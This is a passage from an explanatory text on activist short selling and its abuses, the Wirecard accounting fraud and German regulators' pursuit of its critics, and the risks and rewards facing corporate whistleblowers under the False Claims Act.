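In *Short and Distort*, Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts examined 1,720 attacks on medium and large companies, published under false names between 2010 and 2017. On average, the share price fell after the attack and then sharply recovered. Mitts also found unusual options trading around the attacks. A writer could buy puts on the shares, publish the attack, and sell the puts the same day. By comparing writing styles, he showed that some writers built a reputation under one name and switched to another when readers stopped believing them. He estimated the total mispricing at more than $20 billion.

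A price recovery doesn't prove that an accusation was false, because investors may overreact to a true one. But if most of these accusations had been true and important, prices should on average have stayed down. Mitts's results apply to authors who used pseudonyms, and his explanation relies heavily on their ability to start again under a new one. An activist who signs his reports with his real name couldn't escape his mistakes that way.

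In one such attack, in July 2018, a writer calling himself Rota Fortunae published an article suggesting that Farmland Partners, an American company that owns farms, might become insolvent. The company's shares fell 39 per cent in a day. It sued, and in 2021 the writer, Quinton Mathews, admitted that key statements had been wrong and agreed to pay the company more than he had made from the trade. Shareholders who sold in the panic had taken their losses three years earlier.

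False bad news can do damage even when nobody intends it. In September 2008 an old article about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company reappeared online, and investors mistook it for news. The shares fell by as much as 76 per cent within minutes, before the exchange halted trading. The mistake soon became widely known, but the shares still ended the day about 11 per cent lower. A dishonest short seller could profit from a much smaller fall, even a brief one.

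Some short sellers may also move prices without publishing anything. Blocher, Engelberg and Reed (2010) reported evidence in *The Long and Short of It* that short sellers manipulate prices at the end of the year, when funds calculate their results and often their managers' pay.

Defenders of activist short sellers usually argue that readers can check the published claims, as they could with Chanos's reading of Enron's filings. Checking is much harder when a claim rests on unnamed former employees. Even when a claim can be checked, doing so takes days and the price moves in minutes, so the ability to check helps investors who wait more than those who sell in fear.

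Companies are biased too, in the opposite direction. Managers who own shares or want to sell new ones gain from a high price, and they publish far more about their companies than short sellers do. Their anger at short sellers is weak evidence of innocence. Among 266 companies that threatened short sellers, accused them of lying or crime, or took some other action against them, shares trailed the market by about 2 per cent a month over the following year, though some of the companies were surely honest. One of them, Solv-Ex, which claimed to have a new way of extracting oil from tar sands, encouraged its shareholders in 1996 to make their shares unavailable for lending to short sellers, and went bankrupt the next year.

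### What it costs to be right

A short seller who is sure that a company is overvalued may still have good reason not to short it. Suppose a share sells for $100 but is worth $80. If lenders charge 30 per cent a year to lend it and the price takes a year to correct, the short seller makes $20 on the fall but pays about $30 in fees. Lenders charge the most for shares that many people want to short, so the shares most widely suspected of being overpriced can stay overpriced the longest.

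A short squeeze is more dangerous. When a rising price forces some short sellers to buy back their shares, their purchases push the price up further and force others to do the same. GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops, was an ideal target in January 2021 because more of its shares had been sold short than were available for public trading. This is possible because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again, so two short sellers can owe the same share to different lenders.

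In January 2021, small investors, many of them encouraging each other on the internet forum Reddit, bought GameStop shares in large numbers. The price rose from less than $20 at the start of the month to a peak of $483 on 28 January. SEC staff later concluded that short sellers buying shares to close their positions accounted for only a small part of the purchases, so small investors' enthusiasm probably did more to keep the price up. Melvin Capital, a hedge fund that had bet against the company, lost about half its value that January and closed the following year.

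GameStop also sold new shares at the higher prices, raising about $1.7 billion in 2021 and making bankruptcy much less likely. Short sellers who had judged the business correctly in 2020 were wrong about it by the summer of 2021 because investors had overpaid for the new shares.

Lawsuits are another cost. Overstock, an online retailer, sued the short-selling firm Rocker Partners in 2005, accusing it of conspiring with a research company to publish damaging reports. Four years later the firm, by then called Copper River, paid $5 million to settle. In the meantime Overstock had twice corrected its accounts. Suits like Farmland's let injured companies get redress, but any suit is expensive to defend, and a small short seller has to use his own money while the company can use its shareholders'.

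Governments can also ban short selling, as Germany did in 2019 to protect the payments company Wirecard. And nobody can sell short a company whose shares aren't publicly traded, such as Madoff's firm or a privately owned AI developer.

### The firms that closed

Several of the best-known short sellers have stopped managing other people's money or closed their firms. In November 2023 Chanos told investors that he would close his main funds, which held less than $200 million, down from more than $6 billion in 2008. Share prices had risen for most of those years, and few investors will keep paying a manager whose bets lose money whenever the market goes up. Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, closed his fund to outsiders in late 2025.

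Anderson's decision to close Hindenburg fits this explanation less well. He described the work as all-consuming and said that no particular threat, illness or personal problem lay behind the decision. Some people suspected that he feared prosecution, but there is no good evidence to contradict him. The closures mean that fewer people are doing this kind of work under their own names, although anyone who has left can still publish. Burry, for example, was writing about Nvidia's sales to China in November 2026.

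### The conviction of Andrew Left

Andrew Left, who published as Citron Research, had been one of the most influential activist short sellers for more than a decade. He accused the drug company Valeant of accounting irregularities in 2015 and was largely vindicated. His 2012 report called the Chinese property developer Evergrande insolvent. A Hong Kong tribunal ruled in 2016 that the report was false or misleading and banned him from trading there for five years. Evergrande defaulted in 2021, and Chinese regulators later said that it had inflated its revenue by tens of billions of dollars in 2019 and 2020. That doesn't show that Left was right in 2012, but it makes the tribunal's confidence look misplaced.

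American prosecutors charged him in July 2024. They said he built up a position in a company's shares, made dramatic public statements about it, and then quickly and secretly closed the position while his followers were still acting on what he had said. The alleged trades included bets on rising as well as falling prices, in companies such as Nvidia and Tesla. Estimates of his profits range from at least $16 million (The Irish Times) to more than $21 million (Law Street Media).

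The Straits Times' *Famed short-seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud* describes one of the trades. Early on 8 January 2019, according to prosecutors, Left shorted shares in Roku, which makes devices for streaming television. At 9:41 a.m. he posted that the company was "uninvestible", and the price fell. He then claimed to be "watching Roku from the side", as if he had no money at stake, and made $700,000 that day.

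Short sellers close their positions by buying shares, so a follower who sells in alarm may be selling to the person who caused the alarm. Prosecutors used Left's private messages to argue that he understood this. After one quick trade in a cannabis company, he wrote that profiting from small investors who followed him was like taking candy from a baby. Prosecutors also accused him of giving hedge funds advance notice of his reports for a share of the profits, hiding the payments with false invoices, and pretending to manage outside investors' money.

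Left took the risk of testifying in his own defence, which allowed prosecutors to question him. He said that he believed everything he had written and knew of no rule about how long he had to hold a position after commenting on it. His reports carried a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. Short sellers can also have honest reasons to close quickly. Publishing can lead to a squeeze or a lawsuit and raise the borrowing fee, so someone who expects a share to fall to $10 may sensibly take the profit at $40.

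On 1 June 2026, after two days of deliberation, the jury convicted him on 13 of 17 counts. The Standard reports that he was convicted of running a fraudulent scheme and on 12 of the 16 counts about particular trades, and acquitted on the other four. WTOP News' *Short seller Andrew Left convicted of securities fraud* (2026) lists two more counts among the original charges, one of securities fraud and one of lying to investigators.

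The jurors convicted Left over his trading and what he led people to believe about it, not for criticising companies, and they did not have to decide whether Roku or Tesla was overvalued. Whether the verdict will discourage honest critics depends largely on how much a critic now has to disclose. Left had told readers that he *might* close his positions, but prosecutors argued that he should have said he *would*, since he already intended to.

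Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that other activists began changing their disclaimers soon after Left was charged. Muddy Waters, Carson Block's firm, used to tell readers that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and has added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it had shorted "lots and lots" of the shares just before publishing and would buy lots of them back just after.

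These changes are easy to make, so a critic who is open about his trading can probably continue. Readers may trust him less once they know he plans to close his position within hours, but that information is useful to them. Left's private messages were also unusually damaging, and most honest critics will not have written anything like them.

Block's objection is more technical. He says the judge's instructions asked jurors to consider whether Left, when he tweeted about his positions, should have disclosed his plans to close them. The instruction drew on a Supreme Court case about statements that mislead by omission in the documents a company files before selling shares. Block argues that Left was not selling shares to the public and had no such duty to disclose his plans to his Twitter followers. An appeal court could agree. Until one rules, a short seller who planned to hold his position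 and then changed his mind cannot be sure how a prosecutor would describe it. A federal investigation of other short sellers is still open, and some investors are waiting for the appeal before deciding whether to keep funding activists.

Left is also seeking a new trial. Daniel Bachus, the finance chief of Grand Canyon Education, had testified that Left made false statements about his company. In August the company disclosed an investigation into trading in its shares by someone who was not an employee. It later put Bachus on leave, though nobody has publicly accused him of wrongdoing. Left's lawyers say that Bachus was the only witness to testify that Left told outright falsehoods rather than omitted facts, and that jurors would have doubted him had they known. The court scheduled argument on the motion for 1 December 2026 and moved the sentencing from August to 8 December.

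## Wirecard: when the supervisor pursued the critics

A jury convicted Andrew Left over how he traded. In 2019 Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, suspected critics of the payments company Wirecard of similar manipulation. It banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and reported two journalists to prosecutors before anyone had established whether the critics' accusations were true.

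Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. It was the first company in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, to become insolvent.

### What Wirecard sold

When a customer pays a shop by card, a firm called an acquirer collects the money through the card networks, passes it to the shop and keeps a fee. The acquirer may have to cover refunds if the shop fails to deliver. Wirecard's own bank did this work in Europe. The company said it had no licence elsewhere, so it sent business there to partner firms and shared the fees with them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, describes the arrangement in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). The three largest partners were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in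 the Philippines.

If a partner charged shops €10 in fees and kept €6, Wirecard recorded the full €10 as revenue and the partner's €6 as a cost, leaving a profit of €4. That €4 could stay in a trust account as security, because Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses from refunds and fines. Wirecard counted the trust balances as cash, so its reported profits and cash could both grow without it receiving any money.

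Wirecard's reported revenue rose from €272 million in 2010 to €2 billion in 2018. Its after-tax profits for those nine years add up to about €1.4 billion, less than the sum later found to be missing. When the accounting firm KPMG investigated, it could trace only €85 million from two partners into accounts at Wirecard's bank. Wirecard had given the partners unsecured credit lines of €250 million.

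Wirecard also had real customers. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* describes payments for pornography and online gambling sites as the core of its business. But prosecutors say the company as a whole lost money and survived on bank loans obtained with invented profits. The presiding judge in the Munich criminal trial said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that the partner business existed, according to dpa's *Wirecard-Prozess*.

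### Critics with something to gain

In 2008 the head of a German shareholders' association attacked Wirecard's accounts. The authorities later prosecuted two men connected with the attack, who had not disclosed that they stood to gain if the shares fell. The audit firm EY checked the accounts and later became Wirecard's auditor. From then on, Wirecard could answer accusations by pointing to this case, in which critics had hidden their bets against the company.

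Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* (FT) began a blog series called "House of Wirecard" in April 2015. He questioned how the company accounted for its partners and why it had agreed to pay more than €300 million for Indian payment businesses whose main assets had been valued at €46 million a year earlier. The FT later reported that a fund in Mauritius had bought the most important of these businesses for $37 million, added a loss-making chain of currency exchange kiosks, and sold the package to Wirecard about six weeks later for $326 million. Outsiders could not tell who owned the fund.

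The FT suspected round-tripping, in which a company sends money to an outsider who uses it to buy the company's services. The company then appears to have a paying customer, and an auditor who checks the bank account will find that a payment arrived.

In February 2016 Zatarra Research and Investigations, a firm run by short sellers that had never published research before, accused Wirecard of fraud, money laundering and helping customers evade American restrictions on internet gambling. Zatarra was right to distrust the company, but much of its material dated from 2006 to 2010. Its main charges did not concern the partner business that eventually brought Wirecard down, so the report would not have led readers directly to the missing money.

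BaFin opened an investigation the next month into people suspected of manipulating the market with bets against Wirecard. It also looked at the accusations. Raimund Röseler, who ran its banking supervision, testified that colleagues had analysed the Zatarra report, although he could not remember how BaFin had obtained it (Bundestag, *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/36*, 2021).

The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body with about 15 staff and funded by a levy on listed companies, had first responsibility for checking the accounts. It was still examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, which it had selected by rotation, when a whistleblower sent it a specific complaint in September 2016. An acquirer owes shops roughly as much as it is waiting to receive from the card networks, and in Wirecard's group accounts for 2015 both amounts were €334 million. But in the subsidiaries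 that worked through partners, the matching debts to shops appeared to be missing.

FREP finished its examination of Wirecard in December 2016 and found no sign of false accounting. Two months later the German business monthly *Manager Magazin* published further doubts about the company. BaFin asked FREP the next day whether the article changed its view, and FREP replied that it had already taken the allegations into account. FREP did not select Wirecard for examination again until February 2019.

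ESMA concluded that FREP should have tested the allegations more thoroughly and with more professional scepticism. ESMA's reviewers tried to ignore what they had learned since, which is difficult, but some of their criticisms don't depend on hindsight. FREP's own selection method required it to consider risks reported in the media, and the FT had already published its articles.

### The lawyer in Singapore

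The strongest evidence came from an insider, Pav Gill, who was Wirecard's senior lawyer in Asia. In 2018 a colleague told him about suspicious accounting in the Singapore office, and he brought in Rajah & Tann, a leading local law firm. In a preliminary report, the firm found evidence of forgery and false accounts. Executives in Germany took control of the inquiry, and Gill left under pressure that autumn. His mother contacted journalists, and he gave the FT internal documents. He did not identify himself publicly until 2021.

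On 30 January 2019 the FT reported that a senior executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged and backdated contracts. Two more articles followed within eight days. One described seven sets of suspicious transactions in which about $37 million appeared to have left Wirecard's subsidiaries and come back through outside companies.

Unlike Sherron Watkins at Enron, Gill left with documents that a journalist could publish. But they mainly concerned the Asian offices, so Wirecard could treat the matter as a local problem. In March it announced that Rajah & Tann had finished its work and that the corrections would change 2017 revenue by €1.5 million, or about 0.1 per cent.

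FT reporters then examined the partner firms. They visited addresses in Dubai and the Philippines and found tiny offices or none. In April the FT used internal documents to report that the three partners had contributed 95 per cent of Wirecard's 2016 profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. In October it listed 34 customers whose payments Wirecard had supposedly sent through Al Alam. Eight had gone out of business before the period in question, and another 15 told the FT they had never heard of Al Alam.

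Most of this checking needed no legal powers. As with Madoff's trades, someone who doubted the records could ask the other parties to the transactions.

### February to April 2019

BaFin moved faster against the critics than it or FREP did on the partner business.

| Date in 2019 | Action over suspected manipulation | Action on Wirecard's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | BaFin opens an investigation, two days after the FT's first article | – |
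| 11 February | – | FREP selects the 2018 annual accounts |
| 15 February | – | BaFin asks FREP to examine the accounts for the first half of 2018 |
| 18 February | BaFin bans new and larger bets against the shares | – |
| 10 April | BaFin files a criminal complaint | – |
| 25 April | – | EY approves the 2018 accounts |
| 30 October | – | FREP extends its examination to the partner business |

The FT first questioned whether the partners' revenue was real on 29 March. BaFin complained to prosecutors 12 days later, while FREP took seven months to add the partner business to its examination. However, BaFin had asked for an examination of the accounts three days before the short-selling ban, so it had not simply declared Wirecard innocent.

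Until 18 April, the ban stopped anyone from opening or increasing a net short position (a bet on a fall that outweighs any shares the trader owns). Traders could keep existing positions, and firms that quote prices to other traders were exempt. BaFin set out its reasons in its *General Administrative Act of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority* (2019). The shares had fallen from €167 to €99 in just over two weeks, and short positions had risen sharply. BaFin feared that this would push the price down further and spread doubt about German markets generally. It cited Wirecard's "importance for the economy" and described two earlier "short attacks", in 2008 and 2016, as "followed and facilitated by negative reporting in the media".

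These observations are just as consistent with fraud. If the FT was right, the shares were worth much less and informed traders should have been betting against them. BaFin said it was protecting proper pricing, but it could not know the proper price without knowing whether the accounts were true, which the order did not address.

Wirecard responded that speculators were feeding stories to the press and profiting from the fall in its share price. Shortly before the ban, its lawyer told Munich prosecutors that Bloomberg journalists were trying to extort money from the company. Prosecutors passed the allegation to BaFin, but no evidence has emerged to support it.

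Short selling of Wirecard did increase. According to *Germany's Bafin bans Wirecard short positions, cites negative reports*, 12.8 per cent of the company's shares were out on loan just before the ban, up from 3.5 per cent at the start of the month. But traders also bet more heavily against a company after reading a convincing article about it, so the timing does not show that they knew of the articles beforehand.

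Wirecard's shares rose after BaFin announced the ban. Celarier (2019), in *Ban on Wirecard Short Sales Cost Short Sellers $450 Million*, reported an estimate that short sellers lost that amount on paper within two days. Anyone who bought at the higher price paid more for a company whose accounts were false. In April the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to arrange an investment of about €900 million in Wirecard. SoftBank might have done so anyway, but BaFin's apparent support can only have helped.

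ESMA was badly placed to judge the short-selling ban because it had issued a positive opinion on it. Its 2020 review covered the supervision of financial reporting and did not assess the ban, listing it only among matters that might also be relevant. The investors' group BETTER FINANCE (2020) complained that ESMA had not examined how BaFin dealt with warnings in the press. The complaint is only partly fair, because ESMA did criticise both German bodies for neglecting press reports.

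The criminal complaint accused market participants and two journalists, McCrum and his colleague Stefania Palma, of market manipulation. Munich prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists in September 2020, almost three months after Wirecard's collapse.

### Detectives and hackers

Critics also came under pressure from people they could not identify. Private detectives watched short sellers in Britain. Matthew Earl, one of the two men behind Zatarra, received many e-mails designed to steal his passwords. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, reported in June 2020 that hackers linked to an Indian company had targeted short sellers and journalists investigating Wirecard. The researchers could not establish who had paid the hackers.

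In July 2019 a secret recording surfaced in which an investor in London seemed to know when the FT would publish its next article. Wirecard presented this as proof of collusion. The FT had an outside law firm investigate its reporters, and the firm found no evidence of collusion. The article about Al Alam's supposed customers didn't appear until October, so the accusation probably gained Wirecard at least several weeks.

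An innocent company can reasonably ask whether reporters are leaking their plans to traders, as the accusations against Left show. But even if an investor had known the publication date, that would not have shown that Al Alam had customers.

### The auditor's missing letter

EY approved Wirecard's accounts every year until 2019. An auditor normally checks a bank balance by writing to the bank, because a document supplied by the client or the client's agent could be forged. Wirecard said it had as much as €1 billion in trust accounts at OCBC, a Singapore bank. According to reports after the collapse, EY did not ask OCBC directly about the money for at least three years, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee.

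EY said it had faced an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and that even a thorough audit may not uncover such a fraud. Forged documents and a cooperative trustee would have made the balances look convincing, but auditors write to the bank itself to detect this kind of deception.

The Daily Herald quotes Cansel Kiziltepe, a Social Democrat on the German parliament's committee of inquiry, as saying that EY "could and should have noticed the accounting fraud". Her party had an interest in blaming the auditor, since its candidate for chancellor, Olaf Scholz, was the finance minister responsible for BaFin. But EY's own experience in 2020 supports her claim.

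### From KPMG to insolvency

After the FT's October 2019 article, Wirecard commissioned a special investigation from KPMG. FREP decided to wait for the result before finishing its own examination. In March 2020 Wirecard announced that KPMG had so far found no sign of manipulated accounts.

KPMG reported on 28 April that it could not confirm the trust balances. Wirecard should have had the trustees' bank statements for an account of €1 billion but could not produce them. The company nevertheless said that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts. This reversed the burden of proof, much as NASA's managers had done on the night before the Challenger launch, because Wirecard ought to have been able to prove that it had the money.

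BaFin opened an investigation into Wirecard's own statements the following day. Yet on 7 May it again concluded that there were no substantial doubts about how FREP was conducting its examination, although it had been under way for 15 months. On 2 June BaFin filed a criminal complaint over Wirecard's announcements about KPMG, and three days later prosecutors searched the company's offices.

By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. On 16 June EY told Wirecard that, according to the banks, the confirmations of €1.9 billion were forged. Wirecard revealed the problem two days later and filed for insolvency on 25 June.

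Kurier reports that about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion. That is close to Wirecard's peak market value, so it probably exceeds what they paid for their shares.

### Why BaFin sided with the firm

On the day Wirecard admitted that the money was probably missing, Scholz said the supervisors had done their job. BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, called the affair a disaster the same day, according to a speech by the Christian Democrat member of parliament Hauer (2020), *Rede zum Fall Wirecard am 02.07.2020*. Parliament began a full inquiry that October, and the final report is dated 22 June 2021 (Bundestag, 2021).

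The division of duties between FREP and BaFin explains much of the delay. FREP had no police-like powers of investigation and relied on companies to cooperate. BaFin could take over an examination only if the company refused to cooperate, the company rejected the findings, or BaFin had substantial doubts about FREP's work. Confidentiality rules and vague reports from FREP kept BaFin from learning enough to form any. Such doubts were the reason for only five of the 71 examinations BaFin took over.

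Each body also misunderstood what the other could do about fraud. Within BaFin, the staff who monitored company accounts did not always hear of important articles or complaints that had reached their colleagues. Germany's finance ministry said that BaFin supervised only Wirecard's bank, not the parent company, which did not count as a financial holding company.

These gaps can explain why officials did too little about the accounts, but not why BaFin filed a complaint against the journalists, since it had the authority to do so and chose to use it.

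The opposition parties on the committee blamed a German "siege mentality" towards foreigners and a "longing for a digital national champion", according to BloombergQuint's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal*. They published their findings shortly before a general election and wanted to hurt Scholz, who was running for chancellor, but some evidence supports their explanation. Wirecard was at one point worth more than Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest bank. Angela Merkel, then chancellor, raised Wirecard's interests on a visit to China in 2019, though she told the inquiry that it had received no special treatment. BaFin's order noted the company's importance and that many of the bets against it came from abroad. The evidence suggests that officials found it easier to believe in a foreign attack than in fraud at a German success story, but not that anyone knowingly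 protected a fraud.

ESMA looked for political interference but could not prove any. BaFin had sent the finance ministry at least 17 reports about Wirecard, 14 of them in 2019 and 2020. Some described actions BaFin had not yet taken, which ESMA thought gave the ministry a chance to object. ESMA saw no record of what was said in telephone calls, so the question remains open.

It is also unclear how much trading by BaFin's own staff mattered. A very small proportion of the team that investigated market abuse had traded Wirecard shares or derivatives between 2018 and mid-2020. BaFin said nobody directly responsible for Wirecard had done so, but ESMA objected that BaFin could not check this properly because it did not track what its employees owned. In January 2021 BaFin reported one of its employees to prosecutors on suspicion of insider trading in Wirecard. An official who owned the shares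 would have had a reason to resent the critics, but nobody has shown that such a person influenced the ban or the complaint.

The precedent of 2008 may have been at least as important. BaFin's market abuse staff were responsible for detecting manipulation by traders, and they had already seen a case at Wirecard. New accusations accompanied by a rise in short selling fitted that pattern. Like the SEC officials who looked for front-running at Madoff's firm, they investigated a kind of offence they knew, and the evidence they gathered could not show whether the business was real.

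### What changed

A German law to strengthen the integrity of financial markets took effect in July 2021. It ended the two-stage system, and from 2022 BaFin alone examined listed companies' accounts, with powers to question third parties and search premises. Listed companies must now change audit firms after ten years, and the caps on auditors' liability for negligence are higher. BaFin's staff lost most of their freedom to trade in the companies it supervises. Hufeld and Elisabeth Roegele, the official who had signed the short-selling ban, both left BaFin in 2021. The German audit supervisor later fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest businesses.

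The new powers would have helped an official who already suspected the accounts in 2019, but they do less to stop officials from dismissing criticism because of the critic's motive. The power to ban short selling comes from European law and remains in place. German courts have also rejected investors' claims against BaFin because it acts only in the public interest, so it does not have to compensate them when it wrongly sides with a company against its critics. Germany's highest civil court has ruled that cheated shareholders rank behind Wirecard's other creditors in the insolvency, and they will probably recover little or nothing from it.

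### The trial in Munich

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, went on trial with two former colleagues on 8 December 2022. Prosecutors accuse them of organised fraud, false accounting, market manipulation and breach of trust, and put the damage at €3 billion. Everyone in court accepts that there was a large fraud at the company, but they disagree about who took part.

Braun denies all the charges. He says that the partner business was real and that Jan Marsalek, the former chief operating officer, and others diverted the profits without his knowledge. Marsalek fled in 2020 and remains wanted. Reporting cited in Söller's *Wirecard-Prozess* places him in Moscow under a false identity. Braun has pointed out that he kept most of his own fortune in Wirecard shares. This is some evidence that he did not know they were worthless, but he could also have kept them because he expected the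 fraud to continue.

Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has confessed and supports the prosecution on its main points. He told the court that the figures were "synthetic fictions". The third defendant, the former chief accountant Stephan von Erffa, denies taking part. Bellenhaus has a reason to accuse others because he hopes for a shorter sentence, so documents matter more than usual. The court has seen many that prove the fraud, but by mid-November none had proved Braun's part in it beyond doubt, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026). The chat messages on his phone were gone when he handed it over in 2020.

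The judges have repeatedly said they do not find Braun's account convincing. He has been in custody since the summer of 2020, which would be hard to justify if they thought him innocent. On the 298th day of the trial, the court scheduled the judgment for 14 January 2027, though finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026) notes that further delays are possible. Prosecutors were to begin their closing arguments on 10 December. Braun's lawyer, Theres Kraußlach, relies partly on the failure of BaFin and EY to notice the false figures, and has said she will appeal if the court convicts him.

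## What whistleblowers risk and what they are paid

Pav Gill left Wirecard under pressure soon after he brought in outside lawyers. Sherron Watkins kept her job at Enron but felt like an outcast there. Neither could expect to be paid for speaking up. These risks, with no reward to offset them, help to explain why other employees at both companies who knew something was wrong kept quiet.

### The insider's sum

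An employee who reports wrongdoing may win an award and may put a stop to something harmful. The employer may also retaliate. On average, the employee comes out ahead if this figure is positive:

chance of success × (award + value of stopping the harm) − chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

The value of stopping the harm is personal. It is the amount the employee would give up to see the wrongdoing end.

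Suppose an accountant earning $100,000 a year discovers that her employer, a chain of clinics, is overcharging Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people. If she reports it and the government recovers $5 million, she gets 20 per cent, or $1 million. Her lawyers keep 40 per cent, leaving her $600,000 before tax. She has a 30 per cent chance of getting this money. She also has a 50 per cent chance of losing her job, which would cost her $400,000 in pay over the following years.

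Her expected award is $180,000 and her expected loss is $200,000, so she needs some reason besides the award to report. Because her chance of success is only 30 per cent, she would have to value stopping the fraud at about $67,000 to break even. With no award, she would have to value it at about $667,000, more than six years' pay.

The figures in this paragraph are invented except the 30 per cent, which comes from Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority*. Between 2009 and mid-2020 the Department of Justice joined about a quarter of the suits that whistleblowers brought on the government's behalf. About 90 per cent of the suits it joined settled, compared with about 10 per cent of the others and 30 per cent overall. An accountant considering such a suit has to file before she knows whether the government will join. She could expect to gain $340,000 if it joined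 and to lose $140,000 if it did not.

The average also makes the choice look more attractive than it would be to her. If the two chances are independent, she has a 35 per cent chance of losing her job and getting nothing. She would lose the job immediately, while an award could take years, and few people with a mortgage would value a small chance of a large sum at its average payout.

### How often employers retaliate

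In the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82 per cent of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly. These were scandals at large companies, where managers had a lot to lose.

Ordinary cases seem to go better. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears American federal employees' appeals, surveyed the federal workforce in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, surveys a wider range of employees. In 2017, 44 per cent of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, and in 2020, 79 per cent did. Employers can hardly have become that much harsher in three years, so the result probably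 depends heavily on how researchers choose the sample and word the question.

In a 1999 study by the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, about 69 per cent of whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs or been forced to retire, and 64 per cent said they had been blacklisted in their field. The sample was not random, and people with a painful story may be more willing to tell it.

All these surveys reach only people who spoke up. An employee who is sure of being fired will usually say nothing, so the worst risks may never appear in the figures. Someone whose manager fixed the problem and thanked them may not think of it as whistleblowing, so good outcomes may be missing too. Respondents also judge for themselves whether their treatment was a punishment, and an employer may have had another reason for it. Some of these errors understate the risk and others overstate it, and we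 do not know which is largest.

Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied workplace safety complaints instead of asking people how their employers had treated them. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), they found that employees complained more after their states raised unemployment benefits. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly, so the result suggests that some employees had kept quiet because they could not afford to be fired.

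### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act increases the reward that an insider can weigh against the risks of reporting fraud. Congress passed it in 1863, during the Civil War, to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. A private person could sue on the government's behalf and keep half of what was recovered. Congress cut these rewards sharply in 1943, after widespread abuse, and the suits nearly disappeared. They returned on a large scale after 1986, when Congress guaranteed successful whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery and let the government recover three times its losses. According to Mondaq, these private suits brought in about $2.4 billion of the roughly $3 billion recovered under the act in 2024.

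The whistleblower files the suit in secret so the government can investigate and decide whether to take it over. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone, although the government can still step in later and end the case.

The act also forbids retaliation and entitles a wrongly dismissed employee to reinstatement and double back pay. But employees must show that the act protected what they did, that the employer knew about it, and that the employer punished them because of it. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, Judge Willett (2026) describes the firing of Brook Jackson, who worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company running three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, and then contacted the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia fired her the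 same day, saying she was not a "good fit".

Jackson lost both of her federal claims. The trial judge dismissed her retaliation claim because she had not adequately alleged that the False Claims Act protected her reports or that Ventavia knew of any protected activity. The government at first let her pursue the fraud case alone but later asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the case had no merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would take up too much of its agencies' time. Willett's court upheld both dismissals in November 2026. Because the government was entitled to end the fraud case, the appeal did not settle whether she was right about the clinical trial.

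A whistleblower can receive nothing even from a large settlement. Bud Conyers sued the defence contractor Kellogg, Brown & Root, which settled with the government for nearly $14 million in 2022. According to Bloomberg Law's *KBR Defeats Whistleblower's Challenge to Attorneys' Fees Ruling* (2026), the settlement did not cover Conyers's own claims, so his estate received neither a share of the settlement nor payment of its legal fees.

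### Whether private suits are constitutional

The American constitution gives executive power to the president. Opponents of private suits argue that suing on behalf of the United States is part of that power, and that Congress cannot give it to someone the president neither appointed nor controls. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida accepted part of this argument and dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer of sending Medicare false diagnoses to get higher payments.

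On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeal court for the region, overturned that ruling in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). The question was whether whistleblowers are "officers" of the United States, whom the president or someone acting under him must appoint. According to *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the judges thought they are not, because a whistleblower's role is not a continuing position. It ends with the case, pays at most once, and cannot pass to anyone else.

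The court did not decide whether the government has enough control over these suits, and sent that question back to the trial judge. On 12 November it revived another private suit that had been dismissed on similar grounds (Minsky, 2026, *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling*).

Every federal appeals court that has ruled on the constitutional objections has rejected them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). But three Supreme Court justices have said that the Court should consider the question or that the objections are substantial. A case in another circuit, over a $1.64 billion jury award, could have brought the question to the Supreme Court sooner, but the appeals judges sent the parties to mediation after hearing arguments in March 2026.

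Private suits therefore remain lawful, but a suit filed now may still be in court when the Supreme Court takes up the question. If the Court struck down private suits, the accountant would lose her chance of an award. She would probably keep her protection from retaliation, because an employee who sues over a dismissal sues on her own behalf.

### Protection without an award

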